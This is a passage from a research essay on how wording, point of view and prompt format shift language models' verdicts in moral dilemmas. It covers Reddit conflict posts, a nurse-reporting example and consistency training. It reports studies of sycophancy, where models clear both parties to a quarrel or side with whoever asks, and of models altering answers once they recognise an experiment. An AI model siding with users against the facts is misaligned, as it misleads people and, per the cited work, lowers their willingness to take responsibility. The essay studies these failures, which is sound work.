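of cases, which is about as often as two runs of an identical prompt disagree. The true figure could be much higher. And with more than 11,000 judgements of each version, the gap between the two flip rates is too large to be chance, so something about the third-person version does matter. It could be the voice, the more neutral language or the remaining difference in the questions.

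If the models were discounting the narrator's account as biased, we would also expect a neutral retelling to help the narrator, because the account would no longer seem to come from an interested party. Among the point-of-view flips that changed whether the narrator was to blame, 1,852 went towards blame and 1,254 towards innocence. These counts combine the two versions, so they aren't conclusive, but they lean against this explanation. They fit better with models being gentler on someone who says "I", or with "at fault" being an easier charge to prove.

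A model that trusted the third-person version more would be making an error in the experiment, because the retelling contains only what the narrator chose to mention and is as one-sided as before. The same trust might be sensible outside the experiment, since a neutral account of a quarrel often comes from someone with no stake in it.

### When insisting on innocence backfires

One of the posts came from a man whose girlfriend often has debilitating anxiety after drinking caffeine. She asked him to make her a cup of Earl Grey. He asked whether she was sure and tried to nudge her to change her mind, and she felt judged. He ends the post by asking whether he was the asshole for questioning her decision. Three of the four models gave the verdict that no one was at fault, and the fourth gave a verdict against the girlfriend.

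The edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. In their explanations, Claude called him "paternalistic" and Qwen called him "judgmental and unsupportive", although his nudging was the same in both versions.

Across all the posts, adding a claim of innocence raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models treat self-defence as a sign of low credibility and self-criticism as honest disclosure. In a possible parallel, *The Moral Cost of Agreement* reports that strongly positive prompting by the user produced little sycophancy or even the reverse.

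Could this be a rational inference? It is easy to see why an admission of guilt should count against someone, because innocent people have little reason to make one. It is odder that a denial should count against them too. Bayes' rule allows this only if there is something else the narrator could have said that counts in their favour. Here that would be simply asking the question. In the following invented example, each column shows how often narrators of one kind choose each way of ending a post:

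| | Narrators at fault | Narrators not at fault | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits guilt | 25% | 10% | 2.5 |
| Insists on innocence | 25% | 20% | 1.25 |
| Just asks | 50% | 70% | 0.71 |

A reader who gave a 45% chance that the narrator was at fault would move to 67% after an admission, 51% after a denial and 37% after a plain question. Both the admission and the denial would raise the probability above 50% and so change the verdict to "at fault", and neither change would be an error.

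This defence depends on whether real narrators behave this way, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva give no figures on that. Besides adding a denial, the edit's instructions called for removing anything that contradicted it, and in one post "I felt bad for blowing up" disappeared. Regret is a fact about the narrator, and many people would blame someone less for an outburst they regretted. In the tea story, the edit removed the man's willingness to ask whether he was wrong.

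The tea story is also a weaker illustration than it looks. It produced 26 flips across all the edits, and in 24 of them a model went from clearing the man to blaming him. Only four models were given the version with the claim of innocence, so that edit accounts for at most four of the flips. The rest came from other edits, which suggests that almost any edit could change the verdict in this case.

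Some of the other persuasive edits add evidence, so they are not framing effects. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is a new and relevant fact, and a model that ignored it would judge badly. Reports of what friends think are also evidence, though weak if the friends have heard only one side. Telling a model that others blamed the narrator had the largest effect of the six, raising the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points.

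### Close cases flip most

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured how unsure each model was about 200 of the original posts by running each one 15 times. If *p*ₖ is the share of runs giving verdict *k*, their score is

−(1 / ln 5) × Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ.

The score is 0 when every run gives the same verdict and 1 when all five verdicts are equally common. A two-to-one split between two verdicts gives a score of about 0.4.

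Posts with higher scores flipped more often when edited. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. (The paper's abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71, which doesn't match its analysis.) The predicted chance of a flip rose from 15–25% at a score of 0.05 to 35–55% at 0.4.

Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one were the least stable, and verdicts that blamed only the other party were the most stable. This ordering is more reliable than the exact rates, because the paper reports the flip rate for "no one at fault" as both 30.2% and 54.0%. If a model's values don't rank the possible verdicts in such cases, many of these flips may be permissible. Even a weak clue can change the verdict in a close case, so the size of the point-of-view effect is weak evidence of how much weight the models gave to the narrator's voice.

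### Moving the instructions

Rearranging the instructions, like other formatting changes, gives a model no information about the narrator. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested two rearrangements on 100 unedited posts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions for a model, changed 22.5%. This move changed GPT-4.1's verdicts the most, at 39%, and Claude's the least, at 11%.

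These rates are close to the 24.3% for point of view, which is another reason to suspect that the new labels and questions caused many of the changes there. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva go further and call the format the main source of instability. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they chose the 100 posts so that GPT-4.1's four main verdicts were equally common. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed only the other party, and those verdicts rarely flip. The sample for the format test therefore contained an unusually large share of posts whose verdicts flip easily.

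Removing the instructions, so that the model saw only the post, changed 55% of verdicts. Part of this may be misclassification, because another model sorted the free-form answers into the five categories. It agreed with two human raters only 47.5% and 55.9% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 67.8% of the time. It was much better at judging whether an answer blamed the narrator, so the most reliable finding is that models blamed the narrator less often without instructions. In the larger sample of 1,200 original and edited posts, the models held the narrator solely at fault in 38.2% of answers when they had to give a verdict first, but in only 9.2% when they had no instructions. Having no instructions is much closer to how people ask for advice.

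Reasoning did little to reduce the effects of format. Claude 3.7 gave the same verdict in all three structured formats 69.2% of the time with extended reasoning and 67.8% without it. The rate was 61.3% for DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, and 58.6% for V3, the model it was built on. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 78.4% and GPT-4.1 58.9%, but these two models differ in more than reasoning. Models re-examined their reasoning most on the posts where their verdicts were least stable, so it seems that hard cases prompted the checking but the checking did not stabilize the verdicts.

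### Siding with whoever asks

The leniency of the free-form answers looks like sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than the facts warrant. Sycophancy is hard to prove from a single story, because a model that clears the narrator may simply have different moral standards from the people who blame them. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by presenting both sides of the same conflict.

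The test used 1,591 posts in which the Reddit community had cleared the narrator. GPT-4o retold each story from the point of view of the person the community had blamed. Models read each version separately and had to answer "YTA" (you're the asshole) or "NTA" (not the asshole). On average, the 11 models answered "NTA" to both versions in 48% of pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash did this least, at 15% each, followed by GPT-5 at 22%. GPT-4o did it in 40% of pairs and Llama 3 8B in 68%.

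Suppose exactly one person in each conflict was in the wrong. A model that clears both narrators is then right about one and wrong about the other, whatever the correct moral standard is. If it does this in a share *S* of pairs, the highest accuracy it can reach is

1 − *S*/2,

which is 76% when *S* is 48%. A model that always cleared the narrator would be right half the time, exactly as often as a coin toss. In this test every conflict has one narrator from each side, so being the narrator is no evidence of innocence.

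Conflicting verdicts on the same quarrel can't both be true, although some may be reasonable individually. The model receives only one side of the story, and two judges who each heard a different party could also reach sensible verdicts that conflict. Posters on this forum are judged not to be at fault more often than not, so a model trained on it might learn to give narrators the benefit of the doubt. But that is a poor policy for a model that many people consult. Since either party may describe the quarrel in a flattering way, the model should allow for this bias whichever one is narrating.

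### Are the two stories about the same conflict?

The argument assumes that both versions report the same events and that clearing one party means blaming the other. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) gives an example where both assumptions are doubtful. A model cleared both narrators in the example. In one version, a 15-year-old asks about getting mad at their mother for going out for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner. In the flipped version, the mother asks about going out for "a much-needed night" with coworkers without making dinner.

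The mother's version leaves out the bar and adds her need for a break. The two questions are also about different acts. The mother may have been entitled to go out and her child to be annoyed. On the forum, "NTA" means that the other party is to blame, so applying it to both is a contradiction. But the models had only two labels, and neither was a better fit for the judgement that no one was at fault. Klem and Peters's claim that favouring both users requires inconsistent moral judgements is too strong for a case like this.

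In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang audited the flipped stories and found that 52% had lost important details. When Wang kept only the faithful pairs, the measured rate of siding with both narrators fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial. Wang also found a rate of 49% for DeepSeek R1 and 66% for V3, so reasoning may help more here than it did with changes of format.

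Klem and Peters repeated the test in 2026 with newer models and 1,000 of the pairs. They used both the consumer apps and the APIs, the connections through which developers' programs reach a model. The share of pairs in which each model cleared both narrators was:

| | API | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

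Both columns used the same stories, so any clues in the narrators' voices can't explain the differences between the columns. Lost details and missing labels can't explain them either. Apps usually add instructions about tone and behaviour, which may make a model more or less willing to side with the user, but Klem and Peters could not identify the cause.

Siding with the narrator also seems to be a separate problem from sensitivity to format. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Google model to produce arguments that the model itself rated highly. After training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous dilemmas, down from 14.3%, but it still cleared both narrators in 44.0% of pairs, compared with 45.3% before.

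### Flattery or gullibility?

When Cheng and colleagues retold the stories in the third person, leaving no narrator to please, the share of pairs in which the model cleared both parties changed little. It fell from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and rose from 67% to 68% for Llama 3.3 70B. This suggests that models don't side with narrators only to please them. The retelling did remove much of the comforting language. The share of pairs in which the model offered emotional validation to both sides fell from 69% to 29% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 4% for Llama 3.3 70B.

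So the sympathetic tone depends heavily on the first person, but the verdict mostly doesn't. The models seem to accept whichever account they read, including its choice of facts, even when it no longer comes from the user. That is closer to gullibility than to flattery, and nearly the opposite of discounting a biased witness's account. The distinction between tone and verdict also matters for measurement. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) compares first-person and third-person versions of forum posts by whom the answer blames for the act, and ignores whether the answer opens with sympathy.

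Some evidence from other tasks suggests that models defer more to users than to other people. *BASIL* (2025) found that models' probability estimates shifted more when the prompt stated the user's own belief than when it stated a third party's belief or no belief. This could be rational when the user knows more than the third party, as people often do about their own lives. But in a quarrel, the other person was also there and knows just as much.

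The effect on the person asking is much the same whether the model is flattering them or simply accepts their account. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people. Even one conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict.

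## How can a test separate inference from error?

When a nurse asks a question about a colleague, her choice of words can be a clue to what she knows, but the same words are no such clue if a researcher assigned them at random. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, call a way of prompting ambiguous when it uses one prompt for two questions with different correct answers. In their main example, a model plays a shopper who sees a product at a certain price. A high price is ordinarily evidence that rival products are expensive too, but not if an experimenter set it at random, so the shopper may have reason to act differently in the two cases.

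To tell inference from error, a researcher has to find out whether a wording carries information, whether the model detects it, and whether the model's choice still changes when the wording can't carry information.

### Writing equivalent versions

Take the nurse who suspects that her colleague drinks before work. The researcher starts with a list of everything that both versions will state:

- The nurse smelled alcohol on her colleague's breath on exactly three of their last 20 shifts together.
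- She has not seen the colleague harm a patient.
- If she reports the colleague, the hospital will suspend her without pay while it investigates, and she will not treat patients during that time.
- If she says nothing, the colleague will keep her pay and go on treating patients.
- The colleague has two children and no other income.
- The nurse must do one or the other today.

Both versions include the same list of the good and bad sides of each option, word for word, and differ only in the closing question. One ends "In my place, would you report her?" and the other ends "In my place, would you say nothing?" Because the nurse has to do one or the other, "yes" to one question means "no" to the other.

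"Should I report her?" and "Should I say nothing?" would not work as a test of consistency, because someone who thinks both courses are acceptable can answer "no" to both. A researcher who wants a moral judgement rather than a choice could ask "Would it be wrong to say nothing?" and "Would it be permissible to say nothing?", because consistent answers to these must be opposite.

A researcher can also reword the facts. In *Meaning and framing*, Fisher (2020) explains when two such descriptions are equivalent. They must use contradictory expressions, such as "made" and "missed" for a basketball shot, with amounts that add up to the whole. The numbers must also be exact, since "at least 60% made" doesn't entail "at least 40% missed". "Smelled of alcohol on exactly three of 20 shifts" and "did not smell of alcohol on exactly 17 of 20 shifts" meet these conditions. "Drunk on three shifts" and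 "sober on 17" do not, because someone can be neither drunk nor sober.

Reviewers should then try to imagine a situation in which one version is true and the other false. This test is stricter than the usual check. When two reviewers audited 100 of the edited Reddit posts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, both judged that every edit preserved the core moral conflict, and 94% of the posts passed all five checks. But two stories can share a conflict even when one could be true and the other false, for example when an edit removes the narrator's regret.

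### Changing one thing at a time

A question can push towards an answer in several ways at once. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, distinguish the stance of a question, a premise that it presupposes and the topic that it emphasises. The nurse's question could vary in each of these ways:

- Stance: "Would you report her?" names one of the two answers.
- Presupposition: "Would you report her before she hurts someone?" takes it for granted that she will hurt someone if nobody acts.
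- Emphasis: "Given that she has two children, would you report her?" repeats one fact from the list.

The presupposition adds a claim that isn't on the list, so that version fails the entailment check. The emphasis adds no new fact, but it suggests what the nurse thinks matters. If a pair differed in both stance and emphasis, the test could show that the answer changed but not which difference caused the change.

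In one of Kim and colleagues' own examples, an added premise changes the question. A person wants to sue a national chain whose local shop has closed, and the correct category is "courts". But when the prompt asks whether it is a courts question *based on* the person's dissatisfaction with the shop, the answer that counts as correct is "no". The dissatisfaction isn't what makes it a courts question, so a model that answers the two versions differently may be reading carefully.

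Kim and colleagues also point out that no yes-or-no question is neutral, because it has to name one of the answers. They used multiple-choice questions as their neutral reference, on which nine open models averaged between 55% and 62% correct. The models scored between 70% and 90% when a yes-or-no question named the right answer, and between 48% and 62% when it named a wrong one. For the nurse, a neutral version is "Would you report her or say nothing?", with the order of the two options reversed in half the runs. Comparing each one-sided question with this version shows whether both one-sided questions change the answer or only one does.

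### The speaker test

Next, the researcher tests whether the choice of question depends on relevant facts that the prompt omits, such as an earlier complaint about the colleague's drinking. The researcher gives volunteers the list of facts, tells a random half that there was an earlier complaint and the other half that there was none, and asks them all to write to an adviser. They know that the adviser will see only the standard list and their closing question.

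People should write their own question before choosing between the two prepared ones. If hardly anyone writes anything like "Would you say nothing?", the conventions for using it may be too weak to support much inference. The two versions should also match in other features that can leak information. McKenzie and colleagues mention the choice between active and passive sentences, and between "6" and "half a dozen".

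Suppose that 60% of volunteers who know of an earlier complaint choose the wording "Would you report her?", compared with 40% of those who know there was none. These numbers, like all those for the nurse below, are invented. The wording is then some evidence of a complaint, and since a complaint is a reason to report, it supports a shift towards reporting. If the percentages were reversed, the wording would be evidence against a complaint, and a shift towards reporting would be harder to defend.

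The researcher can give models the same task to see whether they have learned the convention. But people's choices matter more for deciding whether an inference is justified, because people write most of the questions that such an adviser receives.

### The listener test

The listener test presents one version of the prompt and asks about what it left out, such as how likely it is that someone had complained before or which way the nurse is leaning. Fisher describes a template for such questions, an experiment by McKenzie and Nelson in which a woman returns to her kitchen and finds that the contents of a glass have changed. When she called the glass "half empty", 80% of people thought it had been full before, compared with 50% when she called it "half full". The gap was larger when the glass was a quarter full, with 94% thinking it had been full if she called it "three-quarters empty" and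 35% if she called it "a quarter full".

Political scientists use similar questions to check their own experiments. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) told 3,080 Americans about a country developing nuclear weapons and described it as either a democracy or not a democracy, to see how this one fact affected support for an attack. People who read "democracy" also thought the country was more likely to be rich, to be mostly Christian and to have been a US ally. With the basic description, the two groups differed in their beliefs about all ten background features. Any of these beliefs could therefore have caused a difference in support for an attack.

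According to Dafoe and colleagues, the ideal background question concerns something that the wording might suggest, that would affect the decision, and that the factor under study could not itself have caused. They asked what the country was like ten years earlier, so that people would not treat its wealth as a result of democracy. Asking about complaints *before* the nurse wrote has the same advantage.

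A model should answer these questions in a separate conversation from the one in which it gives advice. Otherwise the question about complaints may prompt an inference that the model would not have made unasked. The researcher can also compare the model's answers with the speaker test. If a complaint is as likely as not to have happened, Bayes' rule puts the chance of one at 60% after "Would you report her?" and 40% after "Would you say nothing?" A model that answers 90% and 10% is using a relevant clue but gives it far too much weight.

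### Blocking the inference

If the shift comes from an inference, it should disappear once the wording gives the model no new information. The most direct way to test this is to supply the leaked fact. In half the runs of each version, the researcher tells the model that a patient had complained before, and in the other half that nobody had, then compares answers to the two questions within each half.

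Dafoe and colleagues found that this works only in part. When they specified the country's alliances and trade, people's beliefs about those features differed less between the groups, though some difference usually remained. Beliefs about unspecified features, such as religion and oil reserves, differed as much as before. Asking people to think of the situation in general terms had no effect.

Supplying facts can also change the decision. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a competing product, their simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, a rule that real shoppers don't follow so strictly. In the nurse's case, mentioning a complaint may make reporting the obvious choice. Any framing effect would then shrink, even one caused by a meaningless habit, because habits have the most influence when a choice is close. If the model's answers to the neutral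 question go from evenly divided to nearly unanimous when the researcher adds the fact, a smaller framing effect is weak evidence of inference.

Another approach keeps the facts the same and chooses the wording at random. Dafoe and colleagues did something similar by writing a chance event into the story. An officer shoots at the president of a fragile democracy, and either the president dies and the army takes over, or the bullet hits the president's shoulder and democracy survives. Since luck decided which happened, people can infer little from the outcome about the country's religion or wealth. This design made people's background beliefs more alike than supplying facts did, even about some of the facts supplied.

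However, the details of the chance event matter. In another experiment by Dafoe and colleagues, a company allocated free childcare places by lottery, but people still drew different conclusions about the company depending on whether they had won. The researchers suggest that, because the description never gave the odds, those who lost may have inferred that there were few places.

In the nurse's case, the prompt could say that a fair coin decided which of two equivalent questions appears at the end. More naturally, it could say that the hospital prints equal numbers of two advice forms, each ending with one of the questions, then shuffles them and hands the nurse the top one. As a control, other runs should include the same story about how an irrelevant detail was chosen, such as the colour of the form. This separates the effect of making the question random from the effect of adding a few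 sentences.

Some evidence suggests that statements of this kind influence models. Gui and Toubia found that every model they tried predicted shoppers' choices more accurately when told that the price was random, with errors falling by between 1% and more than 60%. But the new instructions also told the model to predict a customer's behaviour as an expert instead of playing the customer, and some of the improvement may have come from that change.

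A researcher can also show both questions in every prompt, in either order, but this is of limited use for finding the cause of a shift. Only the order then differs between prompts, so the shift should mostly disappear whether it came from inference or from error. Showing both questions is more useful as a second neutral reference, or as a way to ask the model whether the two questions call for different advice and why. Any reason the model gives, such as a suspicion that there had been a complaint, still needs to be checked with the listener test, because it doesn't prove what caused the shift.

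### Controls for noise and format

All these comparisons need repeated runs of identical prompts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a majority of three runs as their baseline. Such a majority is steadier than a single run, so comparing single runs is simpler, both for identical prompts and for different wordings.

Each version should have several paraphrases, with the same facts and closing question, to test whether the result depends on one particular sentence. Chandramouli and Gernand had Claude Opus 5.5, which was not one of the models they tested, write their paraphrases, and checked that every number and gain or loss wording matched the original. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva similarly did not let the model that edited their posts judge them, since models may favour text they have written.

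The answers need controls too. Every prompt should end by asking for a letter, one meaning "report her" and the other "say nothing", and the researcher should randomise both the letters and their order. A tendency to say "no" or choose the first option then can't produce a shift between the two questions.

### What each explanation predicts

| | Reasonable inference | Error | Unranked options |
|---|---|---|---|
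| Speaker test | People's wording depends on a fact that supports the shift | No such link needed | No such link needed |
| Listener test | Model infers that fact | No inference needed | No inference needed |
| Inference blocked | Shift disappears | Shift remains | Shift may remain |
| Disfavoured option made much better | Model takes it under both wordings | Model may still pass it over | Model takes it under both wordings |
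| "Is each option permissible?" | Answer may depend on the wording | Answer may depend on the wording | Both are, under either wording |

Blocking the inference can't distinguish an error from a choice between unranked options, because a shift can remain in both cases. The last two rows help distinguish them. The researcher might add that the colleague has twice given patients the wrong dose, which makes reporting much better than silence. If the model still recommends silence when the nurse asks "Would you say nothing?", its answer can't be defended as a choice between unranked options. A weak habit might have no effect when one option is much better, though, so recommending reporting under both wordings doesn't prove that the original options were unranked.

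The speaker and listener tests can also give conflicting results. Suppose a model infers from "Would you report her?" that there was an earlier complaint, but people's wording doesn't depend on complaints. The coin would remove the shift, which is the result the table gives for a reasonable inference. The shift would still be an error, because the model relied on a convention that doesn't exist.

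### Taking out the noise

Suppose a researcher writes 400 dilemmas like the nurse's and gives each one to a model twice, once with each question. The model's choice differs between the two questions in 30% of the dilemmas. When the researcher repeats an identical prompt, the choice differs in 8%. How much of the 30% comes from the wording?

For any one dilemma, let *p* be the probability that the model recommends reporting after the first question, and *q* the probability after the second. One run of each will disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two runs of the first question will disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two runs of the second with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting the average of these last two from the first leaves

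*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) − *p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*) = (*p* − *q*)².

Subtracting the noise is therefore valid, but it gives the average *squared* shift in the probability of an answer. The difference of 22 points could mean that the wording completely reverses the choice in 22% of dilemmas, or that it raises the probability of one answer from 0 to 73% in 41% of dilemmas (0.41 × 0.73² ≈ 0.22), with no effect on the rest in either case. The average size of the shift must be between 22 and 30 points, because it can't be smaller than the average squared shift or larger than the flip rate.

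The squaring makes small shifts easy to miss. If a model recommends reporting 55% of the time after one question and 45% after the other, the two questions will produce different answers in 50.5% of comparisons, only one percentage point more than the 49.5% for identical prompts.

Suppose the researcher adds the story about the shuffled forms and the flip rate falls to 10%, with the noise still at 8%. Nearly all of the squared shift disappears, as we would expect if inference caused the framing effect. The remaining 2 points could be due to chance, a complete reversal in 2% of dilemmas, or a shift from 0 to 20% in half of them. If the flip rate had stayed at 30%, inference would be a poor explanation, provided the model had accepted that the wording was random.

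Counting the flips in each direction is also useful. Suppose 116 of the original 120 flips went towards whichever action the question named and 4 went the other way. The net shift is then (116 − 4) / 400 = 28 percentage points. If 24 of the 40 flips with the shuffled forms went towards the named action and 16 went away from it, the net shift is 2 points.

### How large a shift could the information justify?

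A model may draw a reasonable inference and still change its advice too much. A researcher can use the speaker test to estimate how much change would be reasonable. In the nurse's case, the question should move the estimated chance of an earlier complaint to 60% or 40%. The researcher can state these chances outright. Half the prompts give a 60% chance that someone had complained before, the other half give 40%, and all end with the neutral question.

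Suppose the model recommends reporting 7 points more often when it is openly told 60% than when it is told 40%. Information about complaints can then justify about 7 of the 28 points, and something else must explain the other 21.

The researcher can't use Bayes' rule alone to calculate how many choices should change, because that number depends on how many of the dilemmas are close. They can measure the number directly by stating the chances outright.

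To turn the estimate into a cautious upper limit, the researcher should use the largest difference between speakers consistent with the data, along with the upper end of the interval around the 7 points. The limit covers only the facts the researcher thought to test, so if the question also reveals which way the nurse is leaning, the prompts should state that too. The method also takes the model's own use of the information as its standard, so the limit will be too high if the model gives far too much weight to complaints.

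### Showing that no shift remains

If the shift is not statistically significant after the inference is blocked, that doesn't show it has gone, because the experiment may have been too small to detect it. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) makes this point about intervals that include zero.

In an equivalence test, the researcher assumes that a meaningful shift exists unless the data rule it out. The researcher sets a margin in advance, within which a shift is too small to matter, and claims equivalence only if the whole interval around the result lies inside it. Chandramouli and Gernand chose a margin of 10 points and used 95% intervals, which is slightly stricter than the usual test with 90% intervals. With four information cards, GPT-4.1's gap was 4 points and its interval reached 9.4, so it passed. GPT-4o's gap was 6 points, but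 its interval went beyond 10, so they called the result inconclusive.

For the nurse, let *f* be the flip rate, *d* the net shift and *n* the number of dilemmas. The standard error of the net shift is

√[(*f* − *d*²) / *n*].

With *f* = 0.10, *d* = 0.02 and *n* = 400, the standard error is about 1.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from −1.1 to 5.1. That interval is well within a margin of 10 points but extends just past a margin of 5. With only 50 dilemmas and the same percentages, the interval would run from −6.7 to 10.7. It would include zero, but it would also extend past both margins, so the test could not rule out a shift that the researcher had decided would matter.

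The margin should depend on what is at stake. A net shift of 10 points means at least one nurse in ten would get different advice because of how she worded her question, which may be too many. The net shift can also be small because larger shifts cancel out, with answers moving towards the named action in some dilemmas and away from it in others. The researcher should therefore also set a limit on the squared shift, which will usually require repeating each dilemma many times.

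### When the block fails

A model may respond to wording even when the prompt states that it was chosen at random. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a model, Jev, that recommended sentences for a shoplifter. The prompt began with the total from a toss of two dice, and changing this total changed the average sentence.

Other models are better at ignoring random cues. Jhang asked models factual questions after showing them a number that was too high or too low and telling them it came from either a random generator or a reliable source. On a scale where 0 means the random number had no effect and 1 means the answers moved as far as the number did, Qwen3 8B scored about 0.95 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 0.04. In everyday decisions, several models also gave little weight to a default that the prompt described as random, but much more to an informed adviser.

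Repeating the listener test with the story about the shuffled forms included can show whether the block worked. If the model still rates a complaint as more likely after "Would you report her?", it has either missed or not used the fact that the wording was random. A shift in its advice could then still come from an inference, though no longer a reasonable one. If it rates a complaint as equally likely after both questions but its advice still changes, the inference about complaints can't be the cause.

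Mentioning coins or random wording may also reveal to the model that the prompt is part of an experiment. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave gpt-oss-120b the disease problem with and without a statement of which psychological effect was under study. The model chose the sure option more often under the gain wording than under the loss wording, by 2 percentage points without the statement and by 62 points with it. The gap was 79 points on an invented story with the same structure, so the model wasn't just repeating figures from the famous version. It may have produced the pattern it had learned to associate with such experiments.

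A model that recognises a framing test could also do the opposite and give the same answer both times because it knows the aim is consistency. The shift would disappear with the coin, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the earlier shift came from an inference. The shuffled forms are less likely than a coin toss to reveal the test. The control story about the colour of the form also helps, since it should prompt the same suspicion without making the question random. If the shift disappears there too, blocking the inference isn't what removed it.

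Even a clear error in this test may not be a mistake in Funder's sense, because it may come from a habit that serves people well. The speaker test can help check this, because the researcher knows which volunteers had heard of a complaint and can find out what the model advises when the prompt states that fact. The researcher can then compare how often the model matches this fully informed advice when it sees the volunteers' own questions and when it sees the neutral one.

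Suppose the informed advice is to report the colleague if there was a complaint and to say nothing otherwise, and that half the nurses had heard of one. A model that always recommended the action named in the question would match the informed advice 60% of the time, while a model that ignored the wording and always gave the same advice would match it 50% of the time. The first model would change its advice even when a coin toss decided the wording, which is an error, but nurses who chose their own words would still get the informed advice more often from it.

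## Should models be trained to ignore wording?

In the example of the nurses, a model that always recommended the action named in the question gave better advice than one that ignored the wording. Training the first model to be consistent would remove an error but make its advice worse. There is also a good case for that training, because a nurse who wants permission to keep quiet can get it from the first model just by asking whether to keep quiet.

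### Why consistency matters

Two nurses who know the same facts could get opposite advice, and neither would notice, because each sees only one answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out that users and developers implicitly assume this won't happen. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, cite an experiment in which ChatGPT's inconsistent advice on trolley-style dilemmas shifted people's own judgements by more than they realised.

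Nokhiz and colleagues argue that the main moral theories all require consistency, and that developers can't align a model with values it doesn't hold steadily. They also asked three open models to answer several versions of a scenario from the standpoint of one moral theory, and found contradiction rates from almost zero to 78%. This experiment is weaker support for their view, because the versions raised slightly different moral tensions and some of the answers may have differed for good reasons.

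The case is stronger when a model makes decisions about other people. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) reworded a set of yes-or-no decisions so that "yes" was sometimes the favourable answer and sometimes the unfavourable one. Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, favoured non-binary people over men under the positive wording and men over non-binary people under the negative wording. Information leakage is a poor defence of this reversal, because even if a negative question suggests that the asker doubts an applicant, the model has no reason to change which gender it favours.

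Users can also exploit a model that follows their wording, which weakens the case for following it. If every doctor mentioned survival rates to get scarce treatments for their patients, mentioning them would no longer be a useful clue, just as speakers' wording stopped being useful in the competitive rounds of Leong and McKenzie's guessing game.

### Training on matched prompts

The most direct remedy is consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a prompt as if some feature of it were missing. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested it on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. One version trained a model to give the same answer it had given to the plain question, without the suggestion. Another pushed the model's internal activity towards what the plain question produced. Both versions made Gemini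 2.5 Flash and four open Gemma models less likely to adopt the user's wrong answer, without making them less accurate on plain questions.

Every suggestion in that test was wrong, so a model could do well by ignoring all of users' suggestions. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested four forms of consistency training on two small models, using right hints as well as wrong ones. Before training, on questions they got wrong without a hint, the models followed each kind of hint more than half the time. Training reduced both rates by nearly the same amount. Depending on the method, the drop for right hints was between 2 percentage points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

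The models also learned a narrower rule than "ignore hints". In training, the hint always came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the effect of wrong hints.

Ignoring the hints was a sensible response to the training data. Only 239 of the 1,213 training hints (about 20%) were right, while a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. But better hints wouldn't be enough, because the method rewards a model for ignoring a hint whether or not the hint is right. Gupta and colleagues point to another group that used hints that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers regardless of the hint. Those models still did well when the hint was right. This approach would be harder to use for moral dilemmas, which often have no agreed answer to reward.

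Consistency training can also backfire. According to Gupta and colleagues, when Africa and Mani applied it to already sycophantic models, the models became more sycophantic.

### Which answer should the model keep?

Consistency training needs a reference prompt. When a hint in the prompt sways a model's answer, developers can use the same question without the hint as the reference, but the outbreak dilemma has no neutral version. If they trained GPT-4.1 to answer the "die" version as it answered the "saved" version, it would always choose the safe programme. If they did the reverse, it would choose the gamble in more than a quarter of runs under either wording. Both would remove the framing effect, and consistency gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

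Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, turn this into a general objection to removing biases from models. Correcting a bias requires deciding what the right answer is, so the corrected model isn't neutral. In one of their examples, a self-driving car is about to hit three pedestrians and could turn to hit one instead. A car biased towards inaction would carry straight on, which is a moral choice, but training it to turn would be one too.

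They also argue that removing a bias can remove a useful sensitivity to context. They give the example of a doctor who words a treatment's results with the alternatives in mind. This repeats the argument from information leakage, so it needs evidence about how doctors actually speak.

The objection shows that developers have to make a choice, but not that they should leave models as they are. Leaving the bias in place isn't neutral either, because it lets whoever writes the prompt decide the answer. Some changes in a model's answers are also clearly errors, even if we don't know which answer is right. For example, relabeling an option from "Case 1" to "(A)" shouldn't change whom a model says a car should spare.

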